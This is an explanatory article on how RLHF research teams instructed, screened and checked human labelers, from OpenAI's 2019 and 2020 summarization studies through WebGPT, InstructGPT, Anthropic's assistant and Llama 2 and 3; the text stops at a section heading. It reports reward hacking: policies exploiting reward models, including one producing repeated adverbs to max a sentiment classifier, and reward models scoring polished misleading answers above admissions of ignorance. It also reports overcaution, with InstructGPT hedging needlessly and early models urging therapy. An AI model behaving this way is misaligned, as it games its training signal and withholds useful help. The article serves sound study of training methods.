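# Close work with human labelers in RLHF research: the 2020 summarization study and what followed

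## Learning from human preferences, and what went wrong with the labels in 2019

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. Developers use it when people can recognize a good result but cannot write a formula for one, as with a faithful summary or a simulated robot's backflip. They pay people called labelers to compare, rate or write outputs. The model learns whatever standard the labelers apply in practice, so how developers instruct and check them is part of the training method. In 2019, OpenAI trained a language model this way, and its labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones, but its researchers did not. Because of that failure, an OpenAI team worked closely with its labelers in the 2020 summarization study.

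### From comparisons to a reward

Learning from relative judgments is older than the name RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form to two 2011 papers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled it up to deep neural networks, using Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and picked the better clip in each pair. Each judgment took three to five seconds, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

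Such a judgment is a comparison: a choice of the best among two or more outputs for the same input. Comparisons train a reward model, which takes an input x and an output and returns a single number, r. Training adjusts the reward model until the outputs that labelers chose score higher than the ones they passed over. For a pair of outputs, the quantity to minimize is

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, other) )

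where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, use exactly this form.

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred summary 1.2 and the other one 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model assigned a 73% probability to the labeler's choice. The loss is 0.31. If the labeler had chosen the other summary, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have pushed the two scores much harder in the opposite direction. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. Christiano and colleagues compare this method to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other.

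The reward model then trains the policy, the language model that the developer wants to improve. The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. People see very few of these outputs. In the 2019 project, each policy produced two million outputs in training, compared with at most 60,000 human labels.

A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from the model it started as. The training reward is r minus β log(π/ρ), where π is the probability that the policy gives to an output, ρ is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a policy on the scores of an automatic sentiment classifier without this penalty, and it produced strings of repeated adverbs that the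 classifier rated 99.97% positive.

The method tolerates random errors by labelers. Christiano and colleagues assumed that one judgment in ten is random. With enough data, such errors shrink the gaps between scores but don't change their order. A consistent habit, however, can lead the reward model to score one of two equally good summaries higher. If labelers choose the one with copied sentences 80% of the time, the loss is lowest when its score is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, above the other's. The policy then gains those 1.4 points whenever it copies, so a tendency among the labelers can become a near-universal practice in the policy. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a robot control case in which an agent learned behavior that looked right only from the labelers' camera angle.

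This fault, a habit in how labelers judge summaries, is easy to confuse with a reward model that mispredicts its labelers. Stiennon and colleagues measured this misprediction by training policies increasingly hard against one reward model. Labelers liked the summaries more at first, then less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. Fresh labels on the policy's current outputs can correct a misprediction but not a labeling habit, because the same habit affects the new labels.

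### The 2019 study

Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model continued a passage of fiction, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. For these, 5,000 comparisons were enough, and labelers preferred the trained model to the original in 88% and 86% of cases, respectively. The other two tasks were to summarize Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Each text in both datasets has a human-written reference summary; on Reddit, the person who wrote the post also wrote the summary. The main summarization models used 60,000 labels each.

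The labels came through Scale AI, a vendor that recruits and manages labelers for AI developers. Each request contained a text and four candidate outputs, and the labeler picked the best. Using four candidates instead of two provided more information for each text the labeler read. (The loss becomes the negative log of the ratio of e^r for the chosen output to the sum of e^r over all four. With two outputs, this is the formula above.) An earlier version had asked for ratings from 1 to 10. The team dropped it because good labelers used the scale differently from one another, their scores drifted as the policy changed, and someone who gave mostly 7s and 8s could get past the quality filter.

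OpenAI's researchers explained the task to labelers with written instructions and about 100 example comparisons of their own. The instructions for Reddit posts were a few lines long. They described a good summary as one that is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and a bad summary as one that includes information not in the text. They did not mention copying.

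Scale handled quality control. It taught the task to a small group of trusted labelers and collected benchmark items on which several of them agreed. It then mixed those items into the work of a larger pool of freelancers and removed people who did badly on them. Scale also occasionally checked the work against a few labels from the authors. But the routine filter tested whether freelancers matched the trusted labelers, so it would not have caught a shortcut that the trusted labelers shared.

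For the final evaluation, the team took 1,024 texts from each dataset, and three labelers judged each pairing by majority vote. "Lead-3" in the table below is a baseline that involves no learning and copies the first three sentences of each text.

| Pairing | Reddit posts: first option wins | News: first option wins |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model vs. original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| Trained model vs. GPT-2 trained on reference summaries | 97% | 80% |
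| Trained model vs. reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Trained model vs. lead-3 | 45% | 40% |
| Lead-3 vs. reference summaries | 97% | 89% |

Ziegler and colleagues called it worrisome that a model of that size appeared to beat human writers on 96% of posts, and they looked at what it was writing. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. They describe their models as "smart copiers" because the models selected which parts of the source to copy. On Reddit, the trained model copied the first three words of 28% of posts, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey". This is weak evidence that the model learned anything subtle from the labels, since the original GPT-2 also skipped greetings.

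### Why the labelers chose copies

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" offers two explanations for the copying. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions penalized invented information but not copying. The original model sometimes copied and was accurate when it did, so training reinforced the copying. A small check supports this explanation. The researchers read 30 summaries per model from each dataset and counted those that made only statements supported by the source. The copying model passed on 26 of 30 Reddit posts and 29 of 30 news articles. GPT-2 trained on the reference summaries passed on 8 and 19, and often failed because it swapped names or spliced unrelated sentences together.

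Accuracy cannot explain why labelers also preferred copies to the reference summaries, if those were accurate too. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the OpenAI post that accompanied the paper, reports that the researchers found the reference summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. The researchers therefore offered another explanation, that checking whether a summary copies is quick, so a labeler who mainly looks for copied text can work fast. The post states as fact that labelers "want to work as quickly as possible", but this is an inference from the labelers' choices. Neither the paper nor the post gives timings or interviews with labelers, or says how Scale paid them.

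Later evidence weakens the inference for news but mostly not for Reddit. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues again found that labelers, this time ones they had trained themselves, preferred lead-3 to the news reference summaries. To see why, they examined a sample of 143 judgments. In 20 of them, the labeler had rated lead-3 higher by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Of those 20 reference summaries, 13 left out a key point of the article and 10 contained information that was not in it. The likely cause is that news sites write these "highlights" for readers who have already seen the headline. The researchers judged the labelers' preference reasonable, so much of the 2019 result on news may have been a fair judgment of poor reference summaries.

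In 2019, lead-3, which copies a post's first three sentences, beat the reference summaries on 97% of Reddit posts, but simple copying did badly with the 2020 labelers. That reversal is the best sign that the 2019 labelers were applying a different standard, though the comparison is not clean. Stiennon and colleagues kept only reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), because they had noticed that those under 16 tokens were usually poor. Ziegler and colleagues describe no such filter, so their labelers may sometimes have been right to prefer lead-3.

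### How often people agreed

An agreement rate is how often two people choose the same output. It means little without the rate that random choice would give, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. Ziegler and colleagues estimated it after the fact for two of their tasks, using 100 queries that five labelers had each answered and that two authors then answered as well. Their appendix has these figures:

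| Who is choosing | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| An author and a labeler | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two authors | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

In the main text of the same paper, 38% and 46% are the rates at which the authors agreed with Scale's labelers, but in the appendix they are the rates at which labelers agreed with each other. The main text seems to have taken the figures from the wrong row, since the appendix lists each pairing separately with a margin of error. The main-text version has been repeated more widely, including in a survey by Kaufmann and colleagues, who use it as the measure of researcher-labeler disagreement.

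The correction changes the result for Reddit summaries. In the appendix figures, labelers agreed with each other more often (46%) than with the authors (38%). One would expect this if labelers shared a criterion that the authors did not, such as a liking for copied text. The evidence is suggestive at most, because the gap is eight points on a small sample, with margins of five and two points, and it is reversed for the cheerful continuations. All 100 queries also used outputs of the original GPT-2, from before any training on labels, so the figures do not measure how far authors and labelers disagreed about the copied summaries that the trained policy later wrote.

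Even the authors agreed with each other only 61% of the time, compared with 38% for an author and a labeler and 25% expected by chance. Summaries fail in different ways, and two careful people can disagree about whether a missing point is worse than a clumsy sentence. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it, because two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

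### Why nobody caught it in time

The project collected its labels online, meaning that they arrived while the policy was training. The system kept at least 1,000 requests open with Scale at any moment, typically got answers back in about 30 minutes, and retrained the reward model 19 times in the course of a run. There was a good reason for this. As the policy changes, its outputs stop resembling the ones that the reward model learned from, and Christiano and colleagues had found that fresh comparisons kept the policy from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. The summaries seemed to bear this out: labelers preferred the online model to one trained only on labels of the original GPT-2's outputs, on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (In the paper's introduction the Reddit figure is 71%, another place where text and table part ways.)

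But half an hour left little time to check labelers' work. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, some of that person's choices had already gone into the reward model, and the team often noticed a drop in quality only after a run had ended. The benchmark items came from the original GPT-2, so as training moved the policy away from that model, labelers could in principle tell test items from real ones. Ziegler and colleagues blame these conditions for their failure to detect and penalize the preference for copying. But no experiment in the paper tests this directly by comparing hurried labels with unhurried ones, because even the runs that did not need online labels used the same rapid turnaround.

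The evaluation could not have exposed the problem, because the judges came from the same pool of labelers whose choices had trained the model. The researchers call this practice "perilous". A high score shows that the reward model and policy fit the labelers' choices, but it does not show that those choices capture what the researchers care about. They published samples so that readers could judge for themselves. They had also routinely labeled outputs themselves during the project, but they felt uneasy about reporting those numbers and left them out, except for the accuracy check.

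In one accident, the labelers could do little about what they saw. A code change flipped the sign of both the reward and the penalty that keeps text natural. Because the instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, the policy learned to write fluent text of that kind, whatever the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They said afterwards that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which would have let any labeler halt the run, might have prevented it.

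The team's main remedy was to collect labels in batches: gather a large set, check it, train the reward model on it, train the policy with the reward model frozen, then sample from the new policy and start again. Researchers can take as long as they need to check each batch, which helps them find disagreements with their labelers but does not resolve them. In 2020 the team also trained the labelers and gave them regular feedback.

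## What the 2020 team did with its labelers, and what it measured

The 2020 team, Stiennon and colleagues, wanted summaries that were good by their own judgment. They hired labelers because they could not do enough comparisons themselves. They taught the labelers their standard and measured how often a labeler chose the summary that a researcher would have chosen.

### Teaching and checking the labelers

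The researchers began by doing many comparisons themselves. They hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed the cases where they disagreed, and then drafted instructions for a larger group. The instructions came with a glossary of Reddit slang and a worked example. They listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of weight: it represents the post well, reads clearly, is accurate, serves the same purpose as the post, is concise, and matches the post's style. The researchers gave no rule for trading one quality against another and told labelers they would learn this from practice and feedback.

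The team recruited labelers through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and two vendors, Scale and Lionbridge. Each labeler went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had picked and why. The team kept the people who met a minimum threshold for both speed and agreement with the researchers. The paper does not report the threshold or how many people failed to meet it.

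In the main work, labelers read the summaries before they saw the post and wrote down what they took each one to mean, in notes the team called "naive interpretations". This order exposes ambiguities, because someone who already knows the story can fill the gaps in a vague summary without noticing them. It probably also made the suspected 2019 shortcut less rewarding, since a labeler who only looked for copied sentences would still have had to read and restate both summaries. Labelers then compared the two on a nine-point scale, from confidence that one was better to confidence that the other was. The team built its own website for the work, where labelers could explain a choice or object to a question.

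Most comparisons went to a single labeler, but 10–20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used these to measure how often labelers agreed with one another, and showed labelers the cases where they had disagreed. From time to time the researchers also did the task themselves to measure how often each labeler agreed with them. They used that rate to find the confidence level above which the labeler's answers should match their own 80% of the time. To choose between reward models, they tested them only on labels above that level.

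Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room and discuss hard cases there with each other. The researchers held office hours and sometimes video-called a labeler to talk through disagreements. They kept good labelers for the whole project and dismissed the weakest.

Labelers' standards can also shift as they gain experience or as new people join. To check for this, the team included in most batches comparisons between a reference summary and one from a supervised model, which was trained only to imitate reference summaries. A change in how often labelers preferred the reference summary would probably have meant that their standards had shifted, but the rate stayed roughly constant. This check would miss a change in taste that affected both kinds of summary equally.

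Labelers earned an hourly wage. Someone paid per comparison can earn more by spending less time on each one, most easily by reading less. An hourly wage removes that incentive, but labelers still faced some pressure because the team screened recruits for speed and dismissed weak performers. The paper does not give the rate. No one reported how Scale paid the 2019 labelers, so it is unclear whether the hourly wage was a change.

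About 80 labelers worked on the study, according to OpenAI's post about it. The paper's acknowledgments name 36 of them. Of the 21 who answered an optional, anonymous survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and most had a university degree. The labelers produced 64,832 comparisons in what the paper describes as thousands of hours. Even 2,000 hours would mean nearly two minutes per comparison, whereas Christiano and colleagues' contractors had needed three to five seconds to compare a pair of video clips. The researchers collected the comparisons in batches. They trained the first reward model on about 10,800 comparisons and each later one on all those collected by then.

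### How often labelers and researchers agreed

Random choice would give 50% here. The team left out comparisons where either person had no preference. The margins below are one standard error.

| Who is choosing | Which summaries | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| A labeler and a researcher | Pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model | 77 ± 2% |
| Two researchers | Pairs from the same model | 73 ± 4% |
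| A labeler and a researcher | Training data (estimate) | 73 ± 3% |
| Two labelers | Training data | 72% |
| A labeler and a researcher | Final evaluation on Reddit posts | 73 ± 3% |
| Two labelers | Final evaluation on Reddit posts | 73 ± 2% |
| Two researchers who had discussed the cases | Not specified | About 95% |

The four-point gap between the top two rows is smaller than its standard error of about 4.5 points, so labelers may have matched researchers no more often than researchers matched each other. The team took its main figure from these pairs because researchers had labeled more of them than of any other kind. The agreement rate for the training data as a whole is lower. It ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

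Some of the disagreement comes from the task. In one hard case, a woman whose mother had left when she was 14 wrote about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress. One summary covered more of her situation but wrongly said she was unsure whether to try dresses on. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first and three the second. The researchers' 95% suggests that people can settle most such cases by talking, but it does not measure independent judgment, because people who discuss a case may persuade each other.

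#### Comparing 2019 with 2020

The 2019 labelers chose among four summaries and the 2020 labelers between two, so the raw rates are not comparable. One remedy is to ask how much of the possible improvement over random choice each group achieved:

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

The result is 0 for random choice and 1 for perfect agreement. For an author and a labeler in 2019, it is (0.38 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.17. For 2020, it is (0.77 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.54.

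| Who is choosing | 2019, Reddit: observed | Corrected | 2020, Reddit: observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher and a labeler | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |

The corrected agreement rate between researchers and labelers tripled, while the rate among researchers hardly changed. An easier task should have raised agreement among researchers too, so this is some evidence that the labelers' judgments had moved closer to the researchers'.

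The comparison is still rough. The 2019 summaries came from the original GPT-2, and the 2020 ones from a larger model trained on reference summaries. Excluding comparisons where someone had no preference probably raised the 2020 rates, and the formula does not adjust for that. The 2020 figure also reflects both training and selection. Stiennon and colleagues attribute the high agreement to their procedure as a whole, which included turning away people who disagreed with them. They do not report how often recruits agreed with them before training, which would help separate the two effects.

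#### Why three labelers were not much better than one

If labelers make independent mistakes, a majority vote should remove many of them. Suppose each of three labelers makes the researcher's choice with probability 0.72. The majority makes that choice when all three do, or when exactly two do:

0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 ≈ 0.37 + 0.44 = 0.81

On the part of the training data with enough repeated labels, the team found that taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If the labelers' errors had been independent, agreement would have risen to about 81%.

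Shared errors would produce such a gap. If all three labelers misread a piece of slang in the same way, a majority vote can't correct the error. Uneven difficulty has a similar effect. If labelers match the researcher 94% of the time on half the pairs and 50% of the time on the other half, the average is still 72%. A majority vote raises the rate to 99% on the easy half but leaves it at 50% on the hard half, so the overall rate rises only to about 74%.

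The researchers' own inconsistency could account for much of the gap as well. If each researcher departs from a common standard at random, and so matches a colleague only 73% of the time, the calculation for three labelers gives about 78%. The measured 77% therefore doesn't prove that the labelers shared a bad habit. On another sample, all from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, groups of at least three labelers matched researchers 84 ± 3% of the time, compared with 78% for single labelers.

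The team still collected only one label for most comparisons, because it wanted as many comparisons as possible. Collecting three labels for each would have cut the number of comparisons by two-thirds.

### Checking surprising choices

A low agreement rate does not show who is wrong. Labelers had given lead-3, an article's first three sentences, an average of 6.23 on a seven-point scale, against 5.54 for the reference summaries, so the researchers reread 143 judgments of news summaries. Lead-3 was about 50% longer than the reference summaries, which helped it cover more, but the researchers estimated that it would still score slightly higher at the same length, at 5.68.

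A few judgments accounted for much of the difference. Labelers favored lead-3 by three points or more in 20 of the 143 judgments, and favored the reference summary by a similar margin in only seven. Excluding those 20 would have raised the reference summaries' score by about half a point relative to lead-3. The researchers read the labelers' explanations and found that they made sense. Most of the reference summaries in those 20 cases left out a key point, and half contained information that was not in the article.

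The check was useful because it could have shown either the labelers or the researchers to be wrong, and here the researchers changed their minds about the dataset. But it was not blind, because they read the labelers' explanations before deciding whether the choices were reasonable. They also concentrated on the cases that had surprised them most.

The policies learned to write summaries close to the 48-token limit because labelers tended to prefer longer ones. This preference was slight in individual choices, and researchers shared it. Between two summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, labelers picked the longer one 54% of the time and researchers 56%. The reward models favored longer summaries more strongly. When a labeler had improved a summary by shortening it, other labelers preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only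 66% of the time (63% in the paper's main text).

### What the labeler work can explain

In the study's main result, labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The figure for a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model was about 70%, or 65% after adjusting for length. Summary length also accounted for about a third of that model's lead over a supervised model of the same size.

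The comparison with supervised models is uneven, because only the feedback models benefited from thousands of hours of labelers' work. For a fairer test, the team could have paid labelers to spend as long writing good summaries and trained a supervised model on those, but it considered this too expensive.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *on learning to summarize* (2020), raised another objection. The people who judged the final models were apparently the same ones whose choices had trained them, so it was no surprise that they liked the result. The 2019 evaluation had the same weakness, but in 2020 there was better evidence that the labelers' taste was not peculiar to them. Researchers agreed with the labelers on 73% of the final comparisons. On pairs of summaries from the small supervised model, the larger reward model matched the researchers' choice 78 ± 4% of the time, as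 often as a single labeler did. Researchers chose the summary that copied more from the post in 62% of those pairs and labelers did in 58%, so there is no sign of the extra fondness for copying that the 2019 team suspected in its labelers.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement since 2019 came from working closely with labelers. In its post, OpenAI presents its investment in data quality as a response to the earlier failure. In the published NeurIPS reviews of the conference version, *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), the meta-reviewer linked the strong results to the amount of data and the size of the models. Another reviewer praised the thought that had gone into training labelers, but that praise isn't evidence that the training improved the results. Commenters on nostalgebraist's post guessed that better labels and larger models had both helped.

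Several things had changed at once. The models were larger, the labels came in batches, labelers compared two summaries instead of four, and the policy began as a supervised model. No experiment varied the labeler work while holding the rest fixed, though the two papers contain some evidence about the other changes.

The starting model matters most for copying. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had also trained a policy that started from a supervised model, using labels from the same pool of labelers. On Reddit posts, it copied whole sentences 6% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy that started from the original GPT-2. So the 2020 team might have avoided most of the copying without improving its labels. But only 11 of 30 summaries from the policy that started from the supervised model were accurate, and labelers preferred the copying policy's summaries on 80% of posts.

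Size probably explains little of the smaller model's success. In the 2020 study, doubling the size of a reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8 points. At that rate, going from 774 million parameters to 1.3 billion would add a little over one point, although going to 6.7 billion would add between five and six. A larger policy may also write better summaries from the same reward. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduced the summarization work with a different family of models, found that the gains from training grew with model size. It used GPT-3.5 rather than human labelers to judge those comparisons.

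The 2020 team came closest to testing label quality directly when it tried removing its weaker labels. Low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but leaving them out made the model worse. Dropping the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either. This is what one would expect if the weaker labelers' errors were mostly random. Even the weakest labelers in the dataset had been trained and had met the threshold, and the team had no untrained group to compare them with, so these results do not show that training was unnecessary.

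## InstructGPT and later ways of collecting feedback

OpenAI reused most of the 2020 procedure in its next three projects. The material was harder, ranging from whole novels to almost anything a customer might type, and it became more difficult to define what labelers should count as good. Anthropic then gave labelers much less guidance, and Meta bought far more comparisons.

### Books and web research

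In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize novels by summarizing short passages and then summarizing the summaries. They rehired many of the 2020 labelers, again at an hourly wage, and talked with them often on Slack. A second labeler often wrote a detailed critique of a finished task, and the labeler who had done the task could reply. When two labelers had each read a whole book, they agreed nearly 80% of the time on which model-written summary was better.

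To counter the 2020 labelers' preference for long summaries, the team also told labelers to treat a summary's length as a budget and judge how well the writer had used it. Length then had no significant effect on their ratings, which suggests that an instruction can remove a labeling habit that researchers know about.

This project also ran a version of the test that the 2020 team had thought too expensive. The same labelers wrote summaries and compared them, so the team could measure which was the better use of their time. On short passages, a model trained on 10,000 written summaries plus 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries. With half as much data, the two methods performed about equally. Comparisons were also more than three times as fast to collect. The advantage of feedback in 2020 therefore probably did not come only from the extra labor behind it.

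*WebGPT* (2021) describes a model that searches the web and answers questions with references. OpenAI gave prospective labelers a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand. The researchers then completed about 100 comparisons and had every labeler do the same ones. Labelers matched researchers 74% of the time and each other 73% of the time. These rates are close to those of the 2020 study, but they are probably a little low by comparison, because the WebGPT team counted half an agreement when only one of two people chose neutral, while the 2020 team left such cases out.

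Each WebGPT comparison took about ten minutes. Before giving an overall verdict, labelers could mark which claims in an answer had support, but for most of the project OpenAI required this only 10% of the time. OpenAI used only the verdict for training. Training the reward model to also predict some of the other ratings did not significantly improve its accuracy, so if the detailed marking helped, it was probably by making labelers read carefully. The team also used a questionnaire to ask labelers which shortcuts they had found to work faster, which the researchers had only guessed at in 2019.

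### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's public testing page. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, had to handle many kinds of tasks, such as writing stories, suggesting ideas and answering questions. Labelers wrote example answers and ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. Ranking nine outputs gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so a labeler could produce many comparisons after reading a prompt once.

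The InstructGPT team hired about 40 labelers through Upwork and Scale AI. It kept the group small to allow "high-bandwidth communication" with people who did the work full-time. As in 2020, labelers went through onboarding and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The researchers rewrote the instructions as they learned what confused people.

Candidate labelers first took a screening test. They flagged sensitive text, such as violent or political material, and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared these flags and rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. Finally, they listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used these lists to assemble a team with varied knowledge. The researchers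 set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flags and on rankings, and a writing score of 6, but they made the final choice subjectively.

In a voluntary, anonymous survey, all 19 respondents said the instructions were clear and they were glad they had done the work. About a third found it repetitive. Roughly half the team did not answer, and the survey did not include people who had failed the screening.

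#### Held-out labelers

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons. Similar results in 2019 and 2020 had been open to the objection that the judges had also trained the model. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired held-out labelers from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data. These labelers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

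Training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and held-out labelers did so 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. People can agree with each other at least this well without passing the screening test, but the test may still have been useful. OpenAI had selected for agreement with researchers and for skill with sensitive text, which neither rate measures. For example, two held-out labelers could agree because both had missed the same insult.

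The two groups may also have judged different material. Held-out labelers did no training work, so their agreement rate presumably comes from evaluations that compared GPT-3 with much better models, and people agree more easily when one output is clearly worse. The screening may even have lowered agreement by bringing together people who were sensitive to different things.

In another experiment, the team divided its training labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on 72.4 ± 0.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6 ± 0.9% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing (19.6 of 22.4 points). Most of what they had learned was therefore common to the labelers. But all five groups had passed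 the same test and worked from the same instructions, so this result doesn't show whether the standard they shared was sound.

### Less guidance, more comparisons

Anthropic's researchers supervised labelers less closely in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Labelers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. The researchers largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, closely checked one.

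About 20 labelers had produced some 80% of the early data. The researchers selected among them by how sophisticated and varied their side of the conversations was, rather than by agreement. This was quick to check, and the researchers guessed that good writers would also be good judges. They invited those they selected to a Slack channel, mainly to make sure the pay was fair and to hear about problems.

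When the researchers later labeled about 320 examples themselves, they agreed with the labelers only about 63% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.26, compared with 0.54 for the 2020 summaries, though conversations may be harder to judge. Yet the largest reward model trained on these labels matched the researchers' labels slightly more often than the labelers did. On a separate test built by Anthropic, it picked the better answer 86% of the time, compared with a reported human average of 75%. One would expect these results if many of the labelers' errors were random and canceled out in training.

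Habits that labelers shared would not cancel out. Labelers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, and the researchers had not expected them to check facts much. The reward model's worst mistakes on the separate test also involved honesty. It scored polished, misleading answers far above plain admissions of ignorance. The researchers suggest this may also have happened because the test examples were written by humans and differed from the model-written text used to train the reward model.

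To collect data on harmful replies, Anthropic asked labelers to provoke the model and choose the *more* harmful of two responses. The model could learn from this data what to avoid, but not how to reply well to a dangerous request. Many early versions of the model told users to seek therapy at any sign of displeasure. Better-trained labelers would not have prevented this, because the problem was the question they were asked.

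For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gathered 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches, about 22 times as many as the 2020 team. Candidate labelers took four tests. In one, they graded and ranked answers in 31 questions and had to match the preferences of Meta's team on more than 26, or at least 87%. This was a higher cutoff than InstructGPT's soft 75%, though the questions may have been easier. Meta also found that example answers from different vendors led to markedly different model performance, so it checked the vendors' work itself.

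| Project | Comparisons | How closely labelers matched researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 summaries | 64,832 | 77% on one set of pairs, 73% in the final evaluation |
| *WebGPT* | 21,548 | 74% |
| InstructGPT | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | Soft cutoff of 75% in screening |
| Anthropic's assistant | About 160,000 | About 63%, measured afterwards |
| *Llama 2* | 1,418,091 | More than 26 of 31 questions in screening |

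Llama 2's labelers also said how much better their choice was, and Meta used this in training:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, other) − m )

The margin m is larger when the labeler saw a clear difference between the two responses. If the preferred response already scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so the margin makes training push the scores further apart. On helpfulness, the reward model then agreed with labelers on 80.7% of pairs where they had called one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% of pairs where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. People also agree less on those pairs, and the model was still close to chance on them after training on a million comparisons.

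*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar process a year later, with more attention to the labelers. Meta reviewed the collected data to give them "systematic, actionable feedback". It also encouraged them to further improve their chosen response by editing it. Ziegler and colleagues had suggested corrections of this kind in 2019.

### Whose standard?

A labeler who always agrees with the researchers will share all their mistakes. Agreement therefore measures conformity to the researchers' judgment, and is only as useful as that judgment is sound. Magee, Arora and Munn (2022) make a related criticism of InstructGPT in *Structured Like a Language Model*. OpenAI assessed its labelers against the researchers' own labels, so the researchers' judgments reached the model through people whom OpenAI had selected and instructed to apply them.

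InstructGPT's tendency to hedge may show how labeling instructions can go wrong. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. A labeler who followed that instruction too faithfully could still have scored well on agreement.

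In a section titled "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues concede much of the criticism. The models reflect the preferences of a few dozen labelers, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They also reflect the preferences of the researchers who wrote the instructions and the customers whose prompts OpenAI used. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that any of these people are the right source of preferences. They add that the average preference may be the wrong target when a text mainly affects a minority, whose views might deserve more weight.

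In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues considered it fairly straightforward to say what makes a good summary. But they already thought that researchers' labels were probably not an appropriate gold standard for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave, and that the people affected should help define good behavior in those tasks.

This distinction also provides the best defense of the 2020 procedure. A narrow task needs a shared standard. If half the labelers reward coverage and the other half reward brevity, the reward model learns a compromise that nobody chose. Agreement with researchers then tests whether labelers have understood the task, and a summary that invents a fact is wrong no matter who reads it. The defense applies to much less of InstructGPT, where summarization made up only 4.2% of the prompts. The InstructGPT researchers also changed the standard partway, telling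 labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

Developers sometimes overrule labelers. When Meta prepared Llama 2's safety data, it excluded every comparison in which the labeler had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, because it believed that people would prefer the safer response. The excluded labels were evidence that some people sometimes preferred the unsafe one.

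### What disagreement does to a reward model

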